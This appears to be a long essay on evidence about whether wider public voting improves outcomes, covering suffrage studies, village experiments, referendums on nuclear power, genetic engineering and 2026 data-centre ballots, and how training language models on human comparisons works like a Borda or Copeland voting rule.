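Ballots can show whether majorities have a favourite, but to find out whether people live better when more of them decide, researchers compare places that gave more people a say with places that didn't. The most useful studies use cases where a lottery, a court ruling or an arbitrary population threshold determined who got a say, so that the places are otherwise similar.

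Even a fair comparison may not reveal why results differ. Suppose one village votes on its river crossing, a similar village leaves the choice to its mayor, and fewer people drown in the village that voted. There are at least four possible explanations:

- better information: voters knew something the mayor didn't, such as where children wade across, and chose a safer crossing;
- redirection: people whom the mayor used to ignore got a bridge near their homes, perhaps at the expense of a road elsewhere;
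- accountability: officials maintain the bridge because voters can punish them if they don't;
- acceptance: villagers look after the bridge because they helped to choose it, and would have done the same for any other.

An improvement in outcomes supports the claim that crowds know better only if it came from better information. It may instead come from redirection, where governments serve the people who have votes, which can save lives even if nobody judges policy well. Researchers rarely observe the reason for an improvement directly, but they can often rule out some explanations by looking at who gained and when.

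### What new voters received

American states gave women the vote at different times between 1869 and 1920. *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (Miller, 2008) used these dates to look for sudden changes in each state. Legislators began voting differently almost at once, and local spending on public health rose sharply. Much of the money paid for door-to-door visits to teach families about hygiene. Child mortality fell by 8–15%, or about 20,000 deaths a year across the country.

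The fall came from infectious diseases that cleanliness helps to prevent, so a general rise in living standards probably doesn't explain it. But states didn't change their laws at random times. Reformers who had just become strong enough to win women the vote might also have been strong enough to win money for public health.

If Miller is right, widening the vote had a very large benefit, but this is weak evidence that larger electorates know more. Bacteriologists had already discovered how these diseases spread, and the new voters only had to care about children's health. Legislators also acted before they could have learned much from women's votes, which suggests they were anticipating what women would want.

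Southern states did roughly the opposite when they used poll taxes and literacy tests to stop black citizens voting. Suresh Naidu's *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (2012) estimates that these laws reduced the number of teachers per child in black schools by 10–23%, with no significant change in white schools. *Valuing the Vote* (2014), by Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington, finds that when literacy tests ended after 1965, state money shifted towards counties with more black residents. Politicians were serving the people who could vote, much as Bagg's defence of equal votes would predict. Changes in what voters knew about schools are unlikely to explain these results.

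In Brazil, paper ballots made it hard for many people to vote. Voters had to write the name or number of each candidate, with only written instructions to help them, although 23% of adults could not read or write a simple note. In 1998, voters in the state of São Paulo chose among 1,265 candidates for the state legislature alone. Officials threw out millions of blank or faulty votes. A new electronic machine let voters type a number and check the candidate's photograph before confirming, although its designers mainly wanted to speed up the count.

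The electoral authority didn't have enough machines for every municipality in 1998, so with few exceptions it supplied only those with more than 40,500 registered voters. *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara, 2015) compared municipalities just above and just below this cutoff. About 78% of votes were valid just below it, and about 90% just above. Turnout was the same on both sides. The gap did not exist in 1994, when everyone used paper, or in 2002, when everyone used machines. In 1998 the gap was about 15 percentage points in municipalities with high illiteracy and 9 points in the rest, so the machines mainly helped less educated people.

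To see whether this changed policy, Fujiwara had to compare whole states, because state governments set the budgets he was interested in. States got the machines at different speeds, depending on how many of their voters lived in large municipalities. Two imaginary states show how the comparison works:

| Share of voters in municipalities above the line | Switched to machines between 1994 and 1998 | Switched between 1998 and 2002 |
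|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 20% |
| 30% | 30% | 70% |

If the machines affected health spending, it should grow faster in the first state during the earlier period and in the second state during the later one. Fujiwara found this pattern, and few other causes would produce a reversal at the same moment. He estimates that the machines gave an effective vote to about a tenth of the electorate, raised health care's share of state budgets by 3.4 percentage points, and increased health spending by 34% over eight years. Among uneducated mothers, the share who had more than seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points, and the share of babies with low birthweight fell by half a point. There was no such change among educated mothers.

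Brazil has only 27 states, so these estimates are less secure than the jump in valid votes. *Free or fair elections?* reports that the machines also made it harder for officials to add extra votes to the count after polls closed, so politicians may have been responding to reduced fraud as well as to new voters. Still, poorer Brazilians depend on public health care while richer ones often pay for their own, so the gains fit the idea that politicians redirected spending toward poorer people. A larger share of spending for health also means a smaller share for something else, and Fujiwara's results don't show what Brazilians lost in exchange.

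*Does Democratization Cause Redistribution?* (2021) compares Sweden and Brazil and concludes that democratisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for redistribution. One reason is that undemocratic governments that fear unrest may also redistribute to the poor.

### Democracy and economic growth

Redirected spending may leave some people worse off, but economic growth can benefit nearly everyone. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) estimates that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20% in the long run, or about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year if spread over 25 years.

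The main difficulty is that countries often become democratic during an economic crisis, when incomes have fallen and would probably recover anyway. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore allowed for each country's recent economic history and for permanent differences between countries. They also used democracy's tendency to spread in regional waves. If a country becomes democratic because its neighbours have, the state of its own economy is less likely to be the cause. This check helps, but whatever sets off a wave may affect growth too. When Soviet control of eastern Europe ended, for example, countries there changed their economies as well as their governments.

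Eberhardt (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth: Comment*, showed that the result is sensitive to leaving out a few carefully chosen observations. When he let the effect differ between countries and allowed for shocks that hit many countries at once, he still found a lasting benefit, but only about half as large. In a shorter article about this work, he notes that the effect may depend on a country's level of development or education, or on whether it became democratic peacefully.

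Reviews of the wider literature have also disagreed. Hristos Doucouliagos and Mehmet Ali Ulubaşoğlu combined 84 studies in *Democracy and Economic Growth* (2008) and found that democracy had no direct effect on growth but had indirect benefits, for example through education and political stability. A larger review by Marco Colagrossi, Domenico Rossignoli and Mario Maggioni in 2020 found a positive direct effect. Democracy probably helps growth somewhat, but nobody has established by how much. The evidence gives little reason to fear that letting the public choose its government makes a country poorer.

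Even a gain of 20% would not show that voters are good judges. A country that becomes democratic usually gets a freer press and legal opposition parties as well as elections, so researchers can't attribute the gain to the number of people voting. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that democracy works through more investment and schooling, economic reform, better public services and less unrest. A government might deliver all of these because it fears losing office, even if most voters couldn't explain how it did so.

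Brazil offers more direct evidence that fear of losing office affects how officials behave. Mayors there may serve only two terms in a row, and the national government has used a lottery to decide which municipalities to audit. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used these audits and found that mayors who could stand again misappropriated 27% less money than those who couldn't. This supports Riker's modest hope that elections can discipline officials.

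### The same options with more people choosing

A better test of whether crowds know more would give similar villages the same kinds of options and change only how many people choose. *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken 2010) came close to this in 49 Indonesian villages that were applying for money to build roads, water supplies and other small projects. Hamlets within each village nominated projects in the usual way. A lottery then assigned 32 villages to choose among the nominated projects at a meeting and 17 to choose by popular vote. About 48 people attended a typical meeting, including 9 to 15 hamlet representatives. The votes drew an average of 807 people, or 79% of those eligible.

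The villages that voted and the villages that held meetings chose the same types of project for the village as a whole. The jury theorem suggests that the larger groups that voted should have chosen much better, if there was a correct choice and villagers were better than chance at spotting it.

One possible explanation is that the representatives already knew what villagers wanted. Another is that local leaders found ways to influence the vote. One village head told Olken that he had planned to use the meeting to direct money to a neighbourhood called Hamlet Five, whose support he needed at the next election. When a popular vote replaced the meeting, he persuaded people in Hamlet Four to vote for Hamlet Five's project by promising to lobby for a road for them later.

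Voting did affect where projects went. Each village also chose a project that only women could nominate and vote on, and under popular voting these projects were more often in poorer hamlets. However, the types of project that women chose moved closer to what village leaders preferred, often roads. Olken suggests that poor women had little influence over what their hamlets nominated, so many voted for a nearby project because the one they preferred was too far away to use.

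The largest change was in how villagers felt about the result:

| What villagers said | Increase under popular voting (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The project matched their wishes | 21 |
| They would benefit from it | 18 |
| They would contribute labour, money or food | 17 |
| They were satisfied with the programme | 13 |
| They would use the project | 10 |

Better projects can't easily explain this. Satisfaction rose even for the village-wide projects, although voting hadn't changed which types were chosen, and it stayed higher after Olken controlled for the project's type and location and whether it was the respondent's favourite. Men in the voting villages, who had no vote on the women's project, were hardly more satisfied with it than men in villages that held meetings. People seem to have been happier because they took part. However, Olken surveyed them before construction began,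 so their answers about using and contributing to the projects were predictions. The exact figures are also uncertain because only 17 villages voted.

*Direct democracy and resource allocation* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2017) reports a larger experiment, in 250 Afghan villages, and also examines what the projects achieved. A lottery determined whether each village chose its projects by secret ballot or at a consultation meeting. Secret ballots reduced local elites' influence over the type and location of projects. Villagers who voted also had a higher opinion of their local economy and government. But Beath and colleagues found no systematic evidence that projects chosen by ballot did more good on average.

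Together, these experiments are the closest thing to a field test of crowd wisdom, and they give it little support. A defender could reply that villagers were mostly deciding who should benefit, a question with no correct answer for a crowd to find. Olken's interviews back this up, since nearly everyone said they would rather have a second-best project in their own hamlet than their favourite project somewhere else. The experiments do support the claim that wider voting can weaken elites and make people more willing to accept a decision.

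Acceptance is valuable, particularly if villagers then help dig the ditches, but it is a poor measure of a decision's quality. In Afghanistan, people became more positive about the local economy, though there was no clear sign that their projects had improved it. An organiser who judged a public vote only by how satisfied people were afterwards could easily mistake their enjoyment of choosing for evidence that they had chosen well.

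### When everyone may attend but few have influence

Secret ballots weakened elites in Afghanistan, but some other forms of direct democracy may strengthen them. After Sweden introduced universal and equal suffrage, local governments with more than 1,500 people had to elect a council, while smaller ones could choose instead to make decisions at town meetings open to every voter. Hinnerich and Pettersson-Lidbom (2014), in *Democracy, Redistribution, and Political Participation*, used this threshold to compare the two systems between 1919 and 1938.

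Hinnerich and Pettersson-Lidbom found that places with town meetings spent 40–60% less on welfare for the poor than places with elected councils. They attribute this to local elites, who found it easier to dominate a meeting than a council. A farm labourer may hesitate to raise his hand against his employer, but he can safely vote for a council candidate in secret. The comparison is strong evidence that the system affected spending, but weaker evidence for this explanation, since people at the meetings may just have wanted lower taxes. The places were also very small, so we can't learn much from them about a national referendum.

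The Swedish result still poses a problem for measuring democracy by how many people are entitled to take part. Rules about time, distance and secrecy can matter more than a formal right to attend. In Indonesia, voting at a polling station near home took villagers about ten minutes, while attending a meeting took about three hours.

An aid programme in Sierra Leone tried to change who had influence in meetings. It gave villages grants for local projects and required them to involve women and others who usually had little say. A lottery decided which villages took part. Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (2012), in *Reshaping Institutions*, then tested whether the villages had kept involving these people. In one exercise, they offered each village a choice between salt and batteries and watched who took part in the decision.

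Casey and colleagues found that the programme improved local public goods in the short run, but had no lasting effect on how villages made decisions or on how much women took part. The villages also received money, so the improvement is hard to credit to participation. Villages that got the same grants without rules about who must take part might have built just as much. *Long-Run Effects of Aid*, a follow-up eleven years after the programme began, reported lasting gains in public goods and modest improvements in local institutions, so the earlier verdict may have been a little too pessimistic.

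Casey and colleagues measured hundreds of outcomes and committed themselves to a plan for analysing them before they saw the results. They showed that without the plan they could have picked out results to argue that the programme strengthened village institutions, or that it damaged them, and both conclusions would have been wrong. Most older studies of participation had no such plan, so a single striking result from one of them deserves some caution.

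### Decisions about people who have no vote

If voting mainly helps people who have a vote, those without one have reason to worry. In Switzerland, foreigners who want citizenship apply to the municipality where they live. Until the early 2000s, about four-fifths of municipalities let their citizens vote on each applicant, usually by a show of hands at a local assembly. Federal court rulings from 2003 led about 600 municipalities to hand the decision to elected councils.

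Hainmueller and Hangartner (2019), in *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?*, followed about 1,400 Swiss municipalities from 1991 to 2009. Where citizens voted on citizenship applications, about 2% of eligible foreigners became Swiss each year. Moving these decisions to councils raised the rate by 1.2 percentage points, or about 60%, and the effect grew over the next three years.

This is one of the most convincing studies of direct democracy. Municipalities had not chosen to switch, and their naturalisation rates had shown no unusual trend in the five years before the change. Applications took three to five years to reach a vote, so a sudden rush of better candidates can't explain the jump. The naturalisation rate also didn't change for foreigners married to Swiss citizens, who could use a separate federal procedure.

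Applicants had already lived in Switzerland for at least 12 years and passed background checks, and voters seem to have paid more attention to nationality than to merit, so the additional approvals were probably not just a sign of lenient councils. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (2013), looked at municipalities where voters had received official descriptions of each applicant. It found that country of origin affected the result more than language skills, integration or economic circumstances. Many voters gave little weight to the relevant information they had, and a larger electorate would not have corrected such a shared bias.

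Discussion doesn't seem to have protected applicants either. The switch to councils had a similar effect whether municipalities had previously decided by secret ballot or at assemblies, where citizens could discuss the applicants.

Hainmueller and Hangartner think accountability explains the difference. Voters could reject someone for being Turkish without saying so, whereas a council had to give reasons, which the applicant could challenge in court. The difference was largest for groups that faced the most prejudice, such as people from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia, and in municipalities with the most xenophobic voters. Naturalisation rates rose after applicants won appeals against arbitrary rejections, but only where politicians made the decisions.

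The councillors may have been just as prejudiced as the voters, so the result does not show that elected politicians are generally kinder to minorities. Hainmueller and Hangartner quote the economist John Matsusaka, who points out that legislatures passed almost all the segregation laws in the American South and that elected representatives interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War. Swiss councils treated foreigners better when they had to explain their decisions to a court. A council that could reject applicants in secret and without giving reasons might have behaved much like the voters it replaced.

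## Public votes on nuclear power, genetic engineering and data centres

Votes on new technologies are harder than those of Swiss voters ruling on citizenship applications or Indonesian villagers choosing a road, who knew roughly what they were deciding. Few voters have seen a new technology at work, and experts often disagree about its dangers. Nobody has run such a vote as an experiment, but several countries have held them, some long enough ago to see what followed.

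### A citizen board in Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Some scientists feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had just issued safety rules that scientists had drafted. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard is based, wanted its own assessment. It halted the riskier experiments in July, and the city appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business.

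The board questioned scientists on both sides for about four months. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH rules. It also proposed that laboratories train their staff, use bacteria that had been weakened further for the riskier permitted experiments, and monitor whether the organisms survived outside the experiment. A city committee would oversee the laboratories. The board wrote that such decisions "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment". In February the council turned the proposals into law and banned the most dangerous class of experiments.

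The experts' rules from the NIH bound only researchers with federal money. The Cambridge law differed most in also covering private companies, which soon began moving to the city.

The feared outbreaks never happened, and the NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978, so both the scientists and the board had probably been more cautious than necessary. The board's extra caution did little harm. The halt lasted about seven months, and Cambridge went on to become one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology, although Harvard and MIT might have attracted the companies anyway.

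This is good evidence that people with no background in a technical dispute can learn enough to reach a sensible decision. It is weaker evidence that they add much to what experts know, since the board mostly accepted the experts' rules. The board was also more like a jury than an electorate, because it was a few residents who studied the question for months.

### Austria's finished reactor

Austria had already built its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, when it held a national referendum on whether to switch the plant on. On 5 November 1978, 50.5% voted against, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Parliament banned nuclear power the next month, and the plant never opened.

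Some people voted for reasons other than the reactor. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no even if they liked nuclear power. The jury theorem applies only when voters answer the same question, and the margin was so small that a few people answering a different one could have decided the result. Kreisky stayed in office and easily won the next election.

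Austria then built a coal-fired power station at nearby Dürnrohr. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *Electricity Generation and Health* (2007) that air pollution from European coal power causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, compared with well under one for nuclear power. Zwentendorf might have produced about 5 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing all of it with average coal power would have caused around 120 deaths a year. The true figure is probably much lower, because Dürnrohr had modern filters and Austria had other sources of electricity.

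Four German reactors of the same basic design as Zwentendorf ran for decades without a major accident, which gives a rough idea of how it would have performed. This does not prove that Austrians were wrong to worry. If each reactor had a 1% chance of a disaster during its lifetime, there would still be a 96% chance that all four ran safely, and people living beside a fifth might reasonably find 1% too high. The vote could therefore have been sensible even if Zwentendorf would have run safely. But the pollution figures make it hard to call the decision good if coal was the likely alternative.

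### Sweden's three ways to say no

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and Sweden's politicians agreed to hold a referendum. Sweden had six reactors in use and six more finished or under construction. A year later, voters chose among three options:

| Option | What it proposed | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | Run up to twelve reactors, then phase them out as the need for electricity allows | 18.9% |
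| Line 2 | The same, with more energy saving and public ownership of major power stations | 39.1% |
| Line 3 | Start no more reactors and close the six in use within ten years | 38.7% |

The remaining 3.3% cast blank votes. No option won a majority. None would have kept nuclear power permanently, so the ballot could not show how many people wanted that. Since Lines 1 and 2 had the same plan for the reactors, parliament could count 58% of votes as in favour of finishing all twelve. It then chose 2010 as the year to close the last one.

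Parliament dropped the deadline in 1997. In 2010, when ten reactors were still running, it voted to let companies replace old reactors with new ones. Owners later closed four of the ten, largely because those reactors were losing money. Parliament has since removed the limit on the number of reactors, and in 2025 it approved state support for building new ones.

Whether Swedes chose well depends on the standard used, and that has changed since the vote. The campaign was mostly about accidents and radioactive waste, but many people now judge power stations by their carbon emissions. The reactors helped to give Sweden electricity with almost no fossil fuel, so by that standard closing them by 1990 would have been a serious mistake. Someone who voted for Line 3 because of the waste has less reason to regret it, because Sweden began building a permanent store for spent fuel only in 2025.

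### Switzerland's temporary ban

In 1998 two-thirds of Swiss voters rejected an initiative that would have banned genetically modified animals and the release of any modified organism. In November 2005 they approved a narrower proposal, to stop farmers growing modified crops for five years while research continued. It won 55.7% of the vote and a majority in every canton.

The time limit gave researchers a chance to inform the next decision. The government commissioned a national research programme, which in 2012 reported no evidence of harm to health or the environment from the modified plants it studied. It also found that the crops then available would bring Swiss farmers little profit.

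Parliament nevertheless kept extending the ban, which now runs until the end of 2030. Opponents could have forced a popular vote on any extension by collecting 50,000 signatures, but none did. The policy seems to suit the Swiss, and the programme's findings suggest they have lost little by it, but there is much less reason to think it has protected them from anything. It also shows that a temporary ban can last a long time even when the research it was meant to allow time for turns out reassuring.

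### Taiwan's missing voters

Taiwan shut its last working reactor, at the Maanshan plant, in May 2025. That August, Taiwanese voters voted on whether the plant should restart once the authorities had confirmed that it was safe. About 4.3 million said yes and 1.5 million said no. The proposal still failed because Taiwanese law also requires yes votes from a quarter of all eligible voters, or about 5 million people. Turnout was just under 30%, and with the same split, about 34% would have been enough.

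The threshold stops a small, keen minority from changing the law while everyone else stays at home. But it also lets opponents win by keeping a campaign quiet instead of persuading anyone. An observer can't tell whether the missing voters were opposed, undecided or content to leave the matter to others.

Although the referendum failed, in November the government accepted the state power company's assessment that restarting Maanshan was feasible. Policy moved towards what most of those who voted had wanted, but it is too early to tell whether they were right.

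### American votes on data centres

AI companies need data centres, buildings full of computers that can use as much electricity as a city. KJZZ's *Where voters stand on state ballot measures* reports that at least 38 American jurisdictions in ten states voted on data centres on 3 November 2026. Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026), written for the election encyclopaedia Ballotpedia, puts the number of measures at 41, of which 40 went against data centres. Press reports based on Redbud Consulting's tracker *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which has its own rules for what to include, put it at 45. In every count, the only measure that did not go against data centres was in the small town of Harwood, North Dakota.

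Ohio had 21 of Ballotpedia's 41 measures. These examples, with unofficial results, come from WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026):

| Place | What voters decided on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hubbard | Ban all data centres | 76% for |
| Urbana | Ban those drawing more than 7.5 megawatts | 77% for |
| Sunbury | Ban those drawing more than 25 megawatts | 79% for |
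| Perry | Limit noise, and make developers who want tax breaks post a bond to back their promises on jobs and tax revenue | 87% for |
| Wilmington | Uphold four rezonings of farmland next to a proposed site | at least 79% against each |
| Grove City | Require a citywide vote on any development above a certain size, power demand or water use | 54.6% for |
| Sprigg | Set up a zoning review for "higher-impact development" | 53% for |

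Some reports exaggerated what voters had done. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) claims that every measure outside Harwood either banned data centres or halted all planned ones. In Bonatesta's breakdown, five were full bans and twelve were partial. Others, such as Perry's bond, were much milder. Some partial bans were still severe. A Kansas measure described in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) imposes a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

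In 27 of the 40 places or contests that went against data centres, voters had to vote yes to restrict or oppose them. The results therefore reflect more than a tendency to vote no when unsure about a measure, which Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025) observe among Californians in *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy*.

The results also do not seem to come only from unusually hostile towns. Most measures reached the ballot because somebody objected to a project, so they are not a random sample. But *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites a poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

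### What the town that said yes was voting on

Harwood's result is weaker evidence of support for data centres than it looks. Residents voted 325 to 105 against a measure that, according to Digi24's *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI*, would have required independent reviews and public hearings for large projects in future. It would not have stopped the $3 billion centre that a company was already building there. The mayor, who campaigned against the measure along with the chamber of commerce, said it was not a referendum on data centres, since it covered other large businesses too. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the measure, said in The Straits Times' *US midterms* that, given the wording on the ballot, "even I would've voted no".

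Ohio's results fit the mayor's explanation. The three closest votes there were in Sprigg, Grove City and Monroe Township, where the measures set up a new procedure for large developments in general. Measures aimed at data centres alone won more easily. The comparison is rough because the towns were different and had different projects nearby, but it suggests that voters wanted fewer data centres more than they wanted a bigger say over development. Port Washington, Wisconsin, is a partial exception, because earlier in the year 66% of its voters backed a requirement for public approval of large tax-funded development districts, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

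### How supporters and critics read the results

Supporters see the votes as people regaining control over what happens where they live. Mother Jones links them to Black environmental groups' long campaign against polluting industry and their demand for a say in whether such facilities get built at all. Many residents had good reason to feel excluded. In Harwood, builders broke ground 21 days after the project became public, and the mayor had signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer.

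The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation of AI, accepts that such decisions are best made locally, even when the answer is no. It objects to treating the results as a mandate for a national ban, as Senator Bernie Sanders has done, and points out that half the measures were in one state and many were not bans. It fears that towns will lose jobs and tax revenue, and that smaller firms will run short of computing power.

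Cato is right that these votes can't justify a national ban. Sunbury's voters decided what to allow in Sunbury, and someone could vote to keep a data centre out of town while hoping another town would take it. But the variety of measures does little to weaken the evidence that people dislike having data centres nearby, since even the mild measures went against data centres.

The number of measures overstates how well voters' judgement was tested. Nine Ohio communities used a model that campaigners had prepared for a statewide proposal, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* reports criticism that the model's 25-megawatt limit has no clear technical basis and relies on outdated data about the size of data centres. If the limit is badly chosen, all nine communities made the same mistake for the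 same reason, so their agreement is little better evidence than one town's vote.

It is far too early to say whether the restrictions have improved people's lives. Most projects with permits are likely to go ahead, according to WVXU. Limits on new data centres may also let owners of existing ones charge higher rents, according to National Law Review, which voters probably did not intend.

### Local votes on distant effects

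Residents are well placed to judge the noise, traffic and loss of farmland that a data centre brings, because they will live with them. They have less control over their other main worry, electricity prices. If a company moves its data centre to the next town on the same grid, the first town may escape the noise but still pay higher bills.

Local votes on data centres can leave the country worse off even if every town judges its own interests perfectly. Suppose a centre would cost its host town $10 million and bring people elsewhere $50 million. The town has reason to vote no, although the country would be better off with a yes. If the centre would instead bring the town $10 million in taxes and add $30 million to bills elsewhere, the town has reason to vote yes, although the country would be worse off. Harwood's mayor feared that if his town turned down its data centre, neighbouring Fargo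 would take it and Harwood would get none of the tax revenue.

The effects of AI itself are even more distant. Someone in Wilmington who thinks advanced AI will cure diseases, or that it may escape human control, could express that view only by voting on four parcels of land. Enough local bans could make computing power scarcer and slow AI development, but nobody asked voters whether they wanted that.

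### How much voters care about AI

Few Americans chose their representatives mainly because of AI. Cato cites an October poll in which less than 1% named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress, and a Gallup poll in which they ranked 10th of 11 issues. But in an exit poll reported in Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor.

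The polls asked different questions. A voter may call six issues major but can name only one as the most important. The low rankings matter because voters in an ordinary election must choose a whole package of policies. If 70% of voters dislike data centres but only 1% would change their vote over them, a candidate can safely ignore the 70%. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate argued in *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives* (2008) that votes on single issues can correct this by bringing policy closer to what most people want on matters that rarely decide elections.

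The data-centre votes are a good example of such a correction, and voters in some places also removed officials. Piqua, Ohio, recalled three city commissioners after the city approved a data centre for Meta, and Urbana recalled its mayor, each by at least 70% of the vote. But a single-issue vote lets people avoid weighing that issue against others. Voters who ban a data centre don't have to say which local service should go without the tax revenue it would have brought.

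### The chatbot initiative that voters never saw

California came closest to a statewide vote on how AI systems treat their users. In October 2025 Common Sense Media, a children's charity, proposed a ballot initiative that would have kept minors away from some chatbots. OpenAI proposed a rival initiative in December. Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026) notes that OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law, and that if both had passed, the one with more votes would have won. Critics called OpenAI's initiative a way to block stronger rules.

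In January 2026 OpenAI and the charity Common Sense merged their proposals. The joint version would have required chatbot companies to estimate users' ages, submit to independent safety audits and stop targeting advertisements at children. It dropped Common Sense's proposed ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. According to LAist, other child-safety campaigners complained that Common Sense had negotiated with OpenAI alone.

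The initiative did not reach the November ballot. The head of Common Sense had already told Axios that ideally the legislature would pass such a law (*OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure*, 2026). The legislature did so in September, with OpenAI's support. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act may have to pay damages.

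The prospect of a public vote may have helped bring this about, though the legislature was already working on the subject. Klaus and colleagues explain that California lets sponsors withdraw an initiative before the election, partly so that they can use it to bargain for a law. OpenAI could threaten to sponsor an initiative as easily as a charity could, and a company can more easily afford to collect the 546,651 signatures required.

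Voters therefore had no direct say in the final terms, unlike the companies. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon all took part in the negotiations. But legislators could hear from several companies and amend the text, whereas voters could only have accepted or rejected a deal between one company and one charity. The merged initiative would also have become part of the state constitution, and Ballotpedia reports that later changes would have needed two-thirds of the legislature. Legislators can more easily correct an ordinary law if it turns out to protect children badly.

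## Public input into how AI models behave

The companies that helped negotiate California's chatbot law still decide most of what their chatbots say, partly by collecting other people's judgments. After a language model learns to predict text, its developer usually trains it further on people's comparisons of its answers. When those people disagree, the training has to settle the disagreement, so it works as a voting rule even if nobody intended it to.

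### Training on people's comparisons

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person called an annotator picks the better one. The developer collects many such choices.
2. The developer trains a second program, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts the annotators' choices.
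3. The developer adjusts the language model so that it gives high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

In the standard version, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer answer X to answer Y with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(score of X − score of Y))

Equal scores predict an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that 73% will prefer X, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%.

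This formula treats disagreement as noise. That is reasonable if annotators are checking arithmetic, because one answer is correct and anyone who picks the other has made a mistake. But if a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat, annotators may disagree because they want different things from a chatbot, and the reward model still gives each answer a single score.

### Why the scores follow the Borda rule

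*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what social choice theory implies about this method. It starts with an ideal case in which the developer knows everyone's preferences and the reward model can give each answer any score. In that case, training ranks the answers exactly as the Borda rule would.

Training raises an answer's reward when the reward model predicts too few wins for it, and lowers the reward when the model predicts too many. Training therefore stops only when each answer's predicted average win rate against the other candidates equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score expressed as a share. The predicted rate always rises with the reward, so the answer with the higher Borda score must also have the higher reward.

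Suppose there are three answers to the question about meat. A gives a firm opinion, B sets out both sides and C declines to answer. Of 100 annotators, 60 rank them A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A.

| | A (opinion) | B (both sides) | C (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda points | 120 | 140 | 40 |
| Head-to-head wins | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Learned score, with A set at 0 | 0 | 0.31 | −1.24 |

The reward model puts B first. Its scores predict that 58% of people prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A. The error comes from fitting three comparisons to one scale. Everyone prefers B to C, which raises B's score, and 40 people like A least, which lowers A's.

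Developers often change the result before training starts, through a step that looks like data cleaning. According to Halpern and colleagues, many reduce each comparison to the majority's choice and discard the size of the majority. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head votes they win. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so A now comes first, and an opinionated answer replaces the balanced one.

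There is a case for each rule, since A is the Condorcet winner and B is nobody's last choice. Critics of the Borda rule complain that it favours bland options over ones that many people love and many others hate, and some users would likewise complain that chatbots are bland.

The third step of training can turn a narrow lead into an answer the model gives almost every time. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score), where β measures how hard the developer pushes towards high scores. If the three answers start out equally likely, the trained model gives B 51% of the time when β is 1. When β is 10, it gives B about 95% of the time, so the 60 people who preferred A would rarely see it.

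### Near-duplicate answers

A ballot lists each candidate once, but a language model often writes the same answer in several wordings. Suppose it writes four versions of B, and annotators split evenly when comparing any two of them. A gets 60 votes against each version of B and 60 against C, for a total of 300. Each version of B gets 40 against A, 100 against C and 50 against each of the other three versions, for a total of 290. A has overtaken B, although no annotator has changed their mind. The extra versions hurt B because they gave each version three ties, while its unanimous win over C still counted only once.

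Voting theorists call such near-duplicates clones. A reward model that is sensitive to clones depends partly on how often each answer happened to come up, which has little to do with what annotators want. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers in crowded regions. If the four versions of B together count as one answer, B leads again. But the developer has to decide how to measure similarity. A program may rate two answers that differ only by the word "not" as almost identical, though they give opposite advice.

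### What comparisons leave out

A real reward model has to score answers that no annotator has seen, so it has to rely on features that answers share. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that this can produce a worse failure, at least for a simple type of reward model. Even if every annotator prefers X to Y, the reward model may rank Y higher. As a crude example, suppose a reward model could use only length, and annotators usually preferred longer answers. It would rank a long answer above a short one that everybody liked better. The Borda rule never overrides a unanimous preference, so this failure comes from the reward model's limits, not the voting rule.

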